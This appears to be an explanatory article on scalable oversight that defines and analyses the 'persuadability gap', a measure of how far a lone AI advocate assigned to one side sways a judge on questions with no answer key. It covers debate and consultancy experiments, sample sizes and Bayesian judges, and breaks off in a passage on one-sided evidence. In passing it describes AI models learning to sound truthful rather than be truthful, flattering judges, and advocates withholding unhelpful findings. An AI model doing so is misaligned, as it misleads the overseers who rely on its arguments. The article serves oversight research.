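# The one-sided persuadability gap: measuring how far a lone AI advocate sways a judge when there is no answer key

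## Why measure a judge's dependence on the advocate's side when there is no answer key?

The persuadability gap measures how much a judge's verdict depends on which side an AI advocate had to argue. An experimenter gives a single AI one of two opposing answers to defend, records what the judge decides, and then repeats the exercise with the AI defending the other answer. The gap is the difference between the two results. It matters most for moral, policy and strategic questions, because they have no answer key, meaning an agreed set of correct answers for marking the judge's verdicts.

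The one-sided persuadability gap belongs to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Developers train and check AI systems largely by asking a judge, either a person or an AI model standing in for one, whether the output is good. This works as long as the judge can tell good output from bad. It fails when the output is, for example, a proof that nobody on the team can follow or a policy analysis that draws on ten thousand documents. The judge then approves whatever looks good, and training pushes the AI towards producing output that looks good. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

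### Debate and the lone advocate

One of the main proposals for dealing with this is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei put forward at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They observed that a person can demonstrate some tasks but can only recognise a good performance of others, such as steering a robot through a backflip with unnatural controls. On the hardest tasks, a person can't do even that, because the flaw in an answer may be too subtle to find unaided. Debate therefore uses a second AI to look for the flaw.

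Both AIs see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one AI's win is the other's loss. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point still in dispute, not survey every possible destination. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. They leave it to experiments to show where that holds.

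Testing whether an opponent helps the judge requires a baseline without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a baseline, called consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, chosen at random with even odds. The judge can question the consultant for as many rounds as seem worthwhile and then gives a verdict. The consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of argument in either format. "Lone advocate" is a plainer name for the consultant.

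Michael and colleagues made the advocate defend a wrong answer half the time because they had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. A lone advocate told to defend the wrong answer simulates the worst case. The even odds also mean that the judge learns nothing from which answer the advocate defends.

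The format resembles ordinary chatbot use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. An ordinary chatbot's recommendation isn't chosen by coin toss, but the user still hears only one party and has to work out alone what that party left unsaid.

### Known answers, hidden from the judge

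An experiment on oversight has an awkward requirement. The judge must not know the answer, and the experimenter must.

Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The experts had the full story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short verbatim quotations they chose to reveal. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help, and most judges began close to 50/50. The question set came with an answer key, and the researchers used only questions on which all readers with unlimited time had chosen the marked answer. Irving and colleagues had already built a smaller version of this setup, in which two AI agents looked at a handwritten digit and the judge, a weak image classifier, saw only a handful of pixels that the agents revealed. The image's label showed which agent was honest.

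With an answer key, the experimenter can measure accuracy. Michael and colleagues, for example, reported that judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The experimenter can also check calibration, or whether judges who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. The key also lets the experimenter reward honest uncertainty. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before the penalty, a judge who put 90% on the correct answer scored about −0.15, and one who put 10% on it scored about −3.3.

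Later experiments use livelier material but still rely on an answer key. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) used contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and scored its judges for accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, picked ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about, and paired true statements with false ones. Much of the theory also assumes there is a correct answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the standard starting point as a function that encodes our true preferences and is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model. These are sensible first assumptions for a mathematical theory, but they leave out much of what people will want advice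 on.

### A question with no key

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks that call for human judgment have subjective or fuzzy descriptions. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI might improve or damage collective reasoning, gives the example of predicting what would happen if the United States made a particular deal with China on how to handle transformative AI, which is roughly AI that could do almost all economically relevant work. A judge could be asked a specific version of this question, such as whether the United States should sign (Answer A) or refuse (Answer B) an agreement with China that caps the computing power either country may use to train a single AI system.

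Suppose the judge is a senior official who is intelligent and busy, with no background in computing. If the lone advocate is assigned answer A, it tells her that neither country wants a race it might lose, that the largest training runs need data centres that use too much power to hide, and that a cap allows time for safety research. If the same AI is instead assigned answer B, it tells her that an inspector in a data centre cannot see what the machines are computing, that better algorithms will make any cap obsolete, and that signing gives up a lead. All of these points are plausible, and an able advocate could defend any of them under questioning.

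It is hard to say which verdict would be correct, partly because the consequences would take years to appear and only one of the two futures will happen. Forethought expects that there will be no ground-truth data for training an AI to forecast more than a year ahead, so the training will have to rely on human feedback instead. Values add to the difficulty, since two people who agreed on every forecast could still weigh national advantage against shared risk differently. The experts in the science-fiction experiment had read the story, but no one here has a text that contains the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own subjective questions, where neither the debaters nor the judge has access to the right answer.

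Without an answer key, we can't measure a judge's accuracy or calibration. Judges in the reading experiment saw two possible scores on screen, one for each answer being correct, and at the end of the session one of them became their actual score. The official who puts 90% on signing would score −0.15 if signing is correct and −3.3 if it isn't, but would never find out which.

Error rates can't be calculated without an answer key either, and neither can some measures of influence that might seem not to need one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a "harmful flip rate" for AI judges, which is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong once the experimenters add a biasing cue. Experimenters can count flips without a key, but they need one to tell which flips are harmful. Measuring Forethought's "asymmetric persuasion", how good an AI is at persuading people of true things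 compared with persuading them of anything, also requires knowing which things are true.

Workarounds for a missing answer key don't help much with the agreement with China. Checking the advocate's facts is not enough, because both speeches to the official could be free of factual error and, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* observes, the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. Another option is to let human judgment define what counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues describe formal analyses of debate that do this for the individual judgments that a human supplies during the procedure. But if the official approves the agreement after one speech and would have rejected it after the other, her judgment is not stable enough to define a single correct answer.

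If developers are going to use debate to train AI systems, someone should test it on the moral and subjective questions those systems will face, where poor feedback could amplify bias or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). According to Carro and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment* takes the view that the questions in oversight experiments should be verifiable. Carro and colleagues disagree, and their position seems stronger. Irving and colleagues had asked for experiments on value judgments from the start.

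### What can still be measured

Forethought remarks that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. The persuadability gap requires only the easier measurement, taken once for each side. Suppose a hundred officials hear an AI argue for signing, and 75 decide to sign. A hundred comparable officials hear the same AI argue against signing, and 35 decide to sign. The gap is 40 percentage points. We can calculate it even though nobody knows how many officials should have decided to sign.

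The question, the AI and the state of the world were the same for both groups. Only the experimenter's instruction changed, and it has no bearing on whether the agreement is a good idea. If the same judge would endorse opposite answers depending on which side the advocate was assigned, the verdict reflects the choice of whoever assigned it. Outside the laboratory, that might be a company, a government or an AI with its own aims. An official who is swayed that easily has in effect handed the decision to whoever writes the advocate's instructions.

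Irving and colleagues proposed a similar test for debate, which also needs no answer key. They wrote that the method is not working if every new statement still swings the judge to the other side when the debate is nearly over, and that one can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way.

A rival and equally respectable intuition is that a judge who never moves learns nothing. An official who had decided to refuse before hearing any argument would contribute nothing to the gap, but she would be useless as an overseer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, find the same tension in courts. The old principle that a court must hear both parties would be pointless if hearing them could change nothing, so a judge who never yields to a compelling argument is a bad judge, as is one who agrees with whoever spoke last.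 Stubbornness is especially worrying on moral questions, because the judge's initial view may be a prejudice. Irving and colleagues wondered whether people could be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Where they can, one would hope to see the judge move.

A judge that picks at random can also have a gap of zero, so a small gap does not show good judgment. Suttle and Lillis note that a judge may look hard to persuade on their own measure either because it thinks for itself or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and is guessing.

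### A quantity without a name

The measure has no settled name, and no publication appears to define it. The closest is Suttle and Lillis's pairwise persuadability. They had pairs of AI models argue opposite sides of appeal cases before an AI judge. They chose cases in which the original judges had split, which suggests that competent lawyers disagree. Pairwise persuadability is how far one model's success rate against the other departs from 50% when the sides are assigned at random, so it measures the effect of a difference in skill between the advocates. The persuadability gap keeps the advocate fixed and changes the side it argues. Two equally skilled advocates would have a pairwise persuadability of zero, even if either one, alone with the judge, could win the verdict for whichever side it was given.

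"Persuadability gap" is a convenient label for a difference that can be calculated from any experiment that assigns a lone advocate to each side in turn, whether or not the experimenters calculated it. Existing experiments already use this design. In 2025, Carro and colleagues alternated the consultant's side and repeated the sessions across 145 scenarios, mostly moral dilemmas, from a pool that also included contested questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran their consultant once for each of the two statements in every pair.

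## How is the gap defined and calculated?

The two sets of judgments that go into the gap are the arms of the experiment. Write P(A | advocate for A) for the share of judges who choose answer A in the arm where the lone advocate argues for A (the vertical bar means "given"), and P(A | advocate for B) for the share who choose A in the arm where it argues for B. The persuadability gap, G, is the difference:

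G = P(A | advocate for A) − P(A | advocate for B)

G ranges from −1 to 1, or from −100 to 100 percentage points. At zero, the assigned side made no difference to the overall result. At 100 points, every judge agreed with whichever side the advocate argued. A negative gap means the advocate moved judges away from the side it argued.

The advocate's success rates give the same number. Let s_A be the share of judgments that go the advocate's way when it defends A, and s_B the share when it defends B. If judges must pick one of the two answers, everyone who doesn't pick A picks B, so P(A | advocate for B) is 1 − s_B. Therefore:

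G = s_A − (1 − s_B) = s_A + s_B − 1

The mean success rate is half of s_A + s_B, so G is twice that rate, minus one. An advocate that wins half its cases on average has a gap of zero, and one that wins three quarters has a gap of 50 points. The formula doesn't require a correct answer. Swapping the labels A and B doesn't change G, so an experimenter can label the answers arbitrarily and still average the gap over unrelated questions.

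The identity also converts some published win rates into gaps. To measure persuasiveness without an answer key, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran each AI consultant once for each answer and averaged its win rate over the two. The gap is twice that average minus one.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 officials hear the advocate argue for signing the agreement with China, and 72 decide to sign. Another 100 hear it argue for refusing, and 41 decide to sign. The gap is 72 − 41 = 31 points. It can also be calculated from the advocate's average success rate. The advocate succeeded in 72% of cases when arguing for signing and 59% when arguing for refusing, an average of 65.5%, and 2 × 65.5 − 100 = 31.

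A different 200 officials would have produced a somewhat different figure. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent judgments is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 4.5 points in the first arm and 4.9 in the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual rule for the difference between two separate groups, which is to square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. The result here is 6.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 18 to 44 points. Zero is well outside this range, but the effect could be modest or could decide over two fifths of the verdicts.

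The gap is the share of followers, who would side with the advocate whichever case it made, minus the share of any contrarians, who would do the opposite of what it urged. The remaining officials would always sign or always refuse, whichever case they heard. In the example, the gap of 31 percentage points equals the share of followers only if there are no contrarians. In that case, 41% of officials would always sign and 28% would always refuse. The same totals would also fit 59% followers and 28% contrarians. That would be a strange population, but each official heard only one side, so both mixes remain possible.

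The success rate must be calculated separately for each arm, and the two rates then averaged. If 150 officials had heard the case for signing and only 50 the case for refusing, with the same success rates, pooling all 200 judgments would give an overall success rate of 68.75% and an apparent gap of 37.5 points. Khan and colleagues had a similar problem when random assignment gave some human judges a greater number of honest consultants than others. They calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, then averaged the two.

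The two formulas can also give different results if judges may abstain. Suppose 10% of the officials who hear the case for refusing decline to choose. The advocate's success rate on that side is then 10 points lower than one minus the share who sign, so s_A + s_B − 1 is 10 points lower than the gap as first defined. Experimenters can avoid this by forcing a choice. Otherwise, they should report abstentions for each arm.

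### Which advocate did the pulling?

A third group of officials, who hear no AI argument, shows how much each advocate contributed to the gap. If 55 of 100 officials in this group sign, the advocate for signing raised the share by 72 − 55 = 17 points, and the advocate for refusing lowered it by 55 − 41 = 14. These two effects always add up to the gap because the unaided share cancels out. An error in the unaided share therefore changes how the gap is divided between the advocates, but not its size.

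The split is much less certain than the gap. With 100 judgments in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 4 to 30 points for the first pull and roughly 0 to 28 for the second. The 3-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 23 points, so these figures don't show that signing was the easier side to argue. The starting point also limits each pull. If 90% of officials would sign unaided, an advocate for signing can add at most 10 points.

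Suttle and Lillis ran a one-sided trial, which measures how far an argument sways the judge in only one direction. They recorded the AI judge's decision in a legal case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result and counted how often the decision changed. That count equals the whole gap if the judge's unaided decision is stable and an argument for that decision would never turn the judge against it. The first condition is doubtful for some models. When Suttle and Lillis repeated cases without arguments, the 20 judge set-ups gave their more common answer between 71% and 97% of the time, so some of the decisions that changed would have changed without the opposing argument.

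It is also somewhat unclear what the unaided group is a baseline for. An official who has heard nothing has not been persuaded, but she also has less information than one who has heard an advocate. If the pull matters more than the gap, a neutral briefing, which informs without trying to persuade, is a better comparison.

### Adding the success rates, or subtracting them

The published measure closest to the gap takes the same two success rates and subtracts one from the other. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, were dissatisfied with judging oversight methods by the judge's accuracy. They imagined a method in which the AI freely picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Since current models mostly choose the right answer when left to themselves, this judge would be very accurate but provide no oversight. They proposed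 measuring instead how much better an AI does when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

The agent score difference measures the gap as log p_T − log p_F, where p_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that. For example, if the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities needn't add up to one, because they come from separate runs.

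Calculating the agent score difference requires an answer key, since swapping the labels "true" and "false" reverses its sign. The gap is the sum of the two numbers, so swapping the labels doesn't change it. The table compares the two measures for four invented judges, with the first row taken from the example above. It uses the difference between probabilities instead of the logarithms to keep both measures on one scale.

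| Judge | Belief in an advocate for the true answer | Belief in an advocate for the false answer | Difference (needs a key) | Gap (needs no key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly swayed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ignores the advocate, 70% sure of the truth | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Believes every advocate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never fooled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second and fourth judges have the same gap but very different accuracy, a difference the gap can't show because it is calculated without an answer key. The gap does reveal the judge who believes everything.

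Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also define an expected agent score, a weighted average of log p_T and log p_F, with weights for how often the AI argues for each answer. With equal weights, as when a coin toss assigns the side, the score is the mean of the two logarithms and can be calculated without knowing which answer is true. This is the closest published equivalent of the gap, G, which is obtained by replacing the logarithms with plain success rates, doubling the mean and subtracting one. The expected agent score describes the judge as much as the AI, because a high score requires a judge who can be persuaded, though Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues treat it as a measure of the AI's capability.

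In a small experiment, they scored several formats on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and five advocate set-ups built from Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models. With squared errors instead of logarithms, the average agent score difference was about 1.4 for debate, 1.2 for the judge alone and 0.3 to 0.4 for consultancy. The expected agent score was consistently high in consultancy, which suggests that GPT-4o mini tended to agree with the consultant whichever answer the consultant defended.

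When an answer key exists, G equals the judge's accuracy with an honest advocate minus its accuracy with a dishonest one. The first accuracy is the honest advocate's success rate, and the second is one minus the dishonest advocate's success rate. For the partly swayed judge in the table, G is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

A large gap also limits accuracy. If the advocate is honest half the time, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 1 − G/2 when G is positive. A gap of 31 points allows at most 84.5%, and a gap of 100 points means accuracy is exactly 50%, since a judge who always agrees with the advocate is right only when the advocate is honest. A small gap doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a judge with a gap of zero can be wrong every time.

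### Verdicts or credences

A judge can give either a final choice, which is used to calculate a verdict gap, or a probability (a credence), which is used to calculate a credence gap. The credence gap is the judges' average probability for A in one arm minus their average in the other.

The credence gap and the verdict gap can differ widely. If every official is 90% in favour of signing after one speech and 60% in favour after the other, the credence gap is 30 points and the verdict gap is zero, because everyone signs both times. If they move only from 51% to 49%, the credence gap is 2 points and the verdict gap is 100. The verdict gap is the natural measure when somebody will act on the decision. The credence gap also captures shifts that don't change the verdict, and it usually needs fewer judgments because credences vary less than verdicts.

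Measuring the gap in credences also has problems. Khan and colleagues had human judges answer on a scale from 5% to 95%, which would cap any credence gap at 90 points. For AI judges, *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta of how easily AI judges change their verdicts, lists three ways to obtain a probability. The first is to ask the model, but models tend to overstate their confidence. The second is to repeat the question and count the answers, which requires more queries and doesn't correct the overconfidence. The third is to read the probability the model assigns to the word that gives its verdict, but many developers no longer expose these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length reaches its verdict before it produces that word. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when swapping the order of the two answers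 had reversed its decision.

### Who judges, and what the judge knows

An official who hears the case for signing and then the case for refusing gives her second verdict after hearing both sides, so that verdict can't measure one-sided persuasion. Experimenters therefore need to randomly assign human judges to separate arms, and the resulting gap describes the group rather than any individual. With an AI judge, an experimenter can clear the context and present the other case to the same judge, which gives a gap for that particular judge on that particular question.

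Clearing the earlier conversation matters because a model's previous answer can change how it responds to an argument. In the trial described above, Suttle and Lillis presented the opposing argument either with only the facts of the case or in a continuing conversation that included the model's earlier decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, changed its decision in 11% of trials in the fresh version and 55% in the continuing one. GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort changed its decision less often in the continuing version, in 6% of trials compared with 19% in the fresh one. A gap measured in a continuing conversation would therefore mix the argument's effect with that of the previous answer. For the same reason, it is safer to take unaided judgments from a separate group or run than to ask the judge for an opinion just before the advocate starts.

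Experimenters must also decide what to tell judges about the advocate. A judge who knows that a coin toss assigned the side can ignore which answer the AI favours and consider only its reasons, whereas one who thinks the AI chose its own side has grounds to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) deliberately studied the second situation in *Confirmation bias*. Their participants saw answers that the AI had reached itself, and knew that it was usually but not always right. This is closer to ordinary use, but a gap can't be calculated because each question has only the arm for the side the AI picked. An experimenter who assigns the side without telling the judge can calculate a gap, but it will combine the force of the argument with trust in the AI. Adding a pair of arms in which the AI names its answer without giving reasons would help to separate the two.

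The order of the answers can create a gap even when the arguments have no effect. Suppose an AI judge ignores the arguments and picks whichever answer is listed first 60% of the time. If the experimenter always lists the advocate's answer first, the advocate succeeds 60% of the time whichever side it argues, and the gap is 20 points. Keeping the order the same in both arms, or randomising it, removes the problem. Khan and colleagues ran each AI judgment of a debate twice with the order swapped. They also found that AI judges favoured longer arguments, and they imposed word limits. Word limits are sensible here too if the AI writes more for one side than the other.

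### Advocates who won't advocate

The formula assumes that the AI argues equally hard for both sides. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answer from the question set and by revising their prompts. On moral and policy questions, a model may argue less forcefully for a position its developer trained it to avoid. This lowers the success rate on that side and shrinks the gap, so the gap may be small even if the judge is easy to sway.

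If the AI refuses outright to argue in some sessions, evaluators must decide whether to count them. Suppose that in the worked example the AI refuses to argue against signing in 20 of the 100 sessions, and that the officials in those sessions vote like the unaided group, so 11 of them sign. The other 80 sessions then account for 30 of the 41 signatures. Excluding the refusals gives a signing rate of 37.5% and a gap of 34.5 points instead of 31. The 31-point gap describes how the AI actually behaves, while the 34.5-point gap is a better guide to what a willing advocate could do, provided that the AI didn't refuse mainly on the hardest cases. Both are worth reporting, along with the number of refusals on each side.

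### One question at a time

An average gap can hide how much the effect varies between questions. An advocate that moves judges by 60 points on half the questions and not at all on the rest has the same average as one that moves them by 30 points on every question. So it makes sense to calculate a gap for each question and look at how large the gaps typically are.

Taking absolute values before averaging can inflate the result, because it treats a gap of −20 as a gap of 20. Suppose the advocate has no effect and an AI judge's verdicts are coin flips, so the true gap is zero. With one run per arm, the two verdicts will differ half the time, so the average absolute gap is 50 points. It is still about 18 points with ten runs per arm and about 6 with a hundred. Keeping the signs lets positive and negative errors cancel, so the average is near zero even with few runs. Suttle and Lillis's measure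 of pairwise persuadability takes an absolute value, so it has the same upward bias in small samples.

AI judges change some of their verdicts even without a new argument. *Jagged Judges* reports that nine frontier models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the request, inserted a string of random characters or swapped the order of two arguments. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how much rewording a request changes an AI judge's verdict, therefore recommends reporting stability relative to the judge's agreement with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples of the same model, where any difference must be noise. This check is easy to adapt to the persuadability gap by running the advocate for A twice and calculating a "gap" between the two runs. The average absolute size of that gap is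 the noise floor for the real measurement.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters its answers, makes verdicts repeatable but can distort the gap. A judge that would choose A 55% of the time after one speech and 45% after the other has a true gap of 10 points. At zero temperature, it may give its more likely answer every time, producing a measured gap of 100 points. A judge that moves from 95% to 60% would show no gap, although its true gap is 35 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and recommends averaging several answers to each question. In his example, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of the overall average by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

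### How many judgments does it take?

Showing that a gap exists is cheap. If the true gap is 31 points, about 40 judgments per arm give an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual two-sided 5% test. Comparing two gaps is far more expensive, and this is what an experimenter must do to find out whether a different format, a better-informed judge or a newer model changes anything. There are now four arms, each with its own sampling error. The number of judgments needed in each arm is approximately

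n = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four arms) ÷ (difference between the gaps)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% test and 80% power. To tell a gap of 30 points from one of 20, take signing rates of 65% and 35% in one pair of arms and 60% and 40% in the other. The sum is 0.935, the squared difference is 0.01, and n comes to roughly 730. The table repeats the calculation for other comparisons, with each pair of arms again balanced around 50%.

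| Gaps to tell apart | Judgments per arm | Judgments in all four arms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 points | about 190 | about 750 |
| 30 and 15 points | about 330 | about 1,300 |
| 30 and 20 points | about 730 | about 2,900 |
| 30 and 25 points | about 2,900 | about 11,600 |

Standard software can calculate the sample size, but it is easy to enter the wrong numbers. *evalci* (2026), a statistics package for comparing language models, calculates sample sizes for a difference between two proportions. Entering the gaps, 30% and 20%, gives about 290, which is far too few, because a gap is a difference between proportions, not a proportion. The correct inputs are the mean success rates, 65% and 60%, which give about 1,470 judgments for each gap, or again about 730 per arm.

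Measuring the gap in credences can reduce the number of judgments needed. If judges' stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points within each arm, distinguishing a 30-point gap from a 20-point gap takes about 200 judgments per arm.

All these figures assume independent judgments, which many experiments lack. A thousand verdicts from one AI judge on ten questions amount to a sample of roughly ten for conclusions about questions in general. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. According to Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. The remedy is to calculate one gap per question and base the standard error on how much those gaps vary between questions. Each question appears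 in both arms, so any tendency of the judge to favour A on that question whoever is arguing drops out of the difference. By Miller's formula for paired differences, this pairing halves the variance of the difference without requiring more judgments if the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5.

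## Does a large gap show that the judge is vulnerable?

A large gap shows that the judge is vulnerable, in the sense that whoever picks the advocate's side also determines many of the verdicts. It doesn't show that the judge reasons badly, because a judge who makes no errors of reasoning can still have a gap of 60 points.

### The limits a gap sets on accuracy

Suppose that every question has exactly one right answer, a coin toss assigns the advocate's side, and the gap is 60 points. Followers then outnumber contrarians by 60 in every 100 judges, so at least 60 judges would change their verdict depending on which advocate they heard. The coin toss determines whether each of these judges is right, so on average they give at least 30 right verdicts and at least 30 wrong ones. The remaining judges, at most 40, would give the same verdict either way, and they could all be right or all be wrong.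 Overall accuracy therefore lies between 30% and 70%.

In symbols, G is a − b, where a is the judges' accuracy when the advocate defends the right answer and b their accuracy when it defends the wrong one. With a fair coin, overall accuracy is (a + b)/2, which equals both a − G/2 and b + G/2. Since a and b must both lie between 0 and 1,

|G|/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |G|/2

The limits depend on a fair coin deciding which answer the advocate defends. If the advocate defended the right answer three quarters of the time, a judge with a 60-point gap could be up to 85% accurate.

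The limits hold even if nobody knows the right answers. If there is a fact about whether the agreement with China is a good idea, a 60-point gap today means that at most 70% of the officials' verdicts are right, even if that fact only becomes clear in 2050. A limit like this is about as much as anyone can learn about accuracy without an answer key.

The limits don't apply if no answer is right. Two officials could disagree about the agreement purely because of their values, without either being mistaken. Opposite verdicts then don't imply an error, so the derivation fails at its first step. It might still hold if we replace the right answer with the one each official would reach after long reflection, in which case at most 70% of the verdicts could match those considered answers. But this only works if an official's considered answer doesn't depend on which speech she heard first, and on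 hard moral questions it might.

### What an ideal judge would do

An ideal Bayesian judge starts with a probability for each answer and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be if that answer were true. If she knows that a coin toss assigned the side, learning that the AI will argue for A gives her no reason to think A more or less likely. She also can't expect the speech to raise her credence on average, because if she expected that, she should have raised it already. Over many questions, her average credence in A should therefore be the same in both arms, so the credence gap should be zero.

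This benchmark applies only if the judge is right about what advocates can do. A judge who underestimates how well an AI can argue for a false answer will be too impressed by a good speech and will have a positive credence gap, even though each of her inferences follows from what she believes. The benchmark also applies only to the average over many questions, because on a single question even an ideal judge might hear surprisingly good arguments from one side.

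There is no such rule for verdicts. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, and an advocate can prove a true answer 60% of the time but can never prove a false one. The judge knows all this. Out of 100 questions on which the AI argues for A, A is true in 50, and the AI proves it in 30. In the other 70, the AI offers no proof, and A is true in only 20. When the AI offers no proof, the probability of A is therefore 20/70, or about 29%, and the judge rejects A.

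The advocate wins 30% of the time whichever side it argues, so the verdict gap is 30 + 30 − 100 = −40 points. Of every 100 cases, the judge is right in the 30 with a proof and the 50 where the advocate defends a false answer, so her accuracy is 80%. When the AI argues for A, her average credence in A is 50%, because she gives A 100% in 30 cases and 20/70 in the other 70. By symmetry, it is also 50% when the AI argues for the other side, so the credence gap is zero.

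The verdict gap can be even more extreme. If proofs exist for only 1% of true answers, a speech without one lowers the judge's credence in the answer it defends from 50% to 49.7%. That is enough to make her reject the answer, so her verdict gap is −99 points and she is almost a perfect contrarian, although the speeches have hardly changed her credence.

People sometimes react to weak arguments in a similar way. Brown University (2011) reported experiments in which weak evidence for a prediction made people think it less likely than if they had received no evidence. In one example, the prediction was about the spread of hybrid and electric cars, and the weak evidence was a $250 tax credit for buying one. This effect, which the university described as defying logic, can be logical when the evidence comes from an advocate, because an advocate who leads with a $250 tax credit probably has nothing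 better.

A rational judge can also have a large positive gap. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly. The best choice is an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant then has a 50% probability of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows how the investigation works and that only 30 defendants are guilty, but it is still rational for her to convict each of the 60.

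If we add a defence lawyer to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, with the same freedom as the prosecutor, the lawyer would investigate nothing. The judge would then acquit everyone, because each defendant has only a 30% chance of being guilty. The verdict gap between prosecutor and defence is 60 points, so the judge is thoroughly exploitable even though she is rational. The credence gap is zero, because her average credence in guilt is 30% in both arms. She is right 70% of the time in each arm, which is the maximum for a 60-point gap but no better than if she had acquitted everyone without listening to either lawyer.

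The prosecutor gets this power by committing to an investigation before knowing the result. If an AI advocate can withhold unhelpful findings and the judge knows this, it has less power over her, because she will treat a lack of good evidence as a bad sign, as she did with the missing proofs.

All these judges know how the advocate got its side. Suppose instead that the experimenter doesn't mention the coin toss, and the judge believes the AI chose its own answer and is right 75% of the time. She ignores its reasons and trusts its record. Her credence in A is 75% when the AI argues for A and 25% when it argues for B. These credences are also rational given her beliefs, and they produce a credence gap of 50 points and a verdict gap of 100.

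| Judge | Verdict gap | Credence gap | Accuracy with randomly assigned sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a proof, available for 60% of true answers | −40 | 0 | 80% |
| Wants a proof, available for 1% of true answers | −99 | 0 | 50.5% |
| Hears either the prosecutor or the defence | 60 | 0 | 70% |
| Thinks the AI chose its side and is right 75% of the time | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A verdict gap alone is therefore not evidence that the judges are irrational. A credence gap is better evidence, but only if the judges know about the coin toss and the experiment covers many questions.

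### People who know they are hearing one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, ran something close to this test on people. Students at San Jose State University considered six short legal cases and predicted how many of 20 other participants, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff. Each student read the background to all six cases, plus the plaintiff's arguments for two of them and the defendant's arguments for another two. A separate group read everything, voted, and made the same predictions.

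In their instructions, Brenner and colleagues repeatedly reminded students that the jurors had read both sides, and explained that chance had determined which side each student saw. The arguments added no facts to the background, and most were easy to anticipate from it. The side a student read therefore carried no information about how the jurors had voted, so the average prediction should have been the same for both sides.

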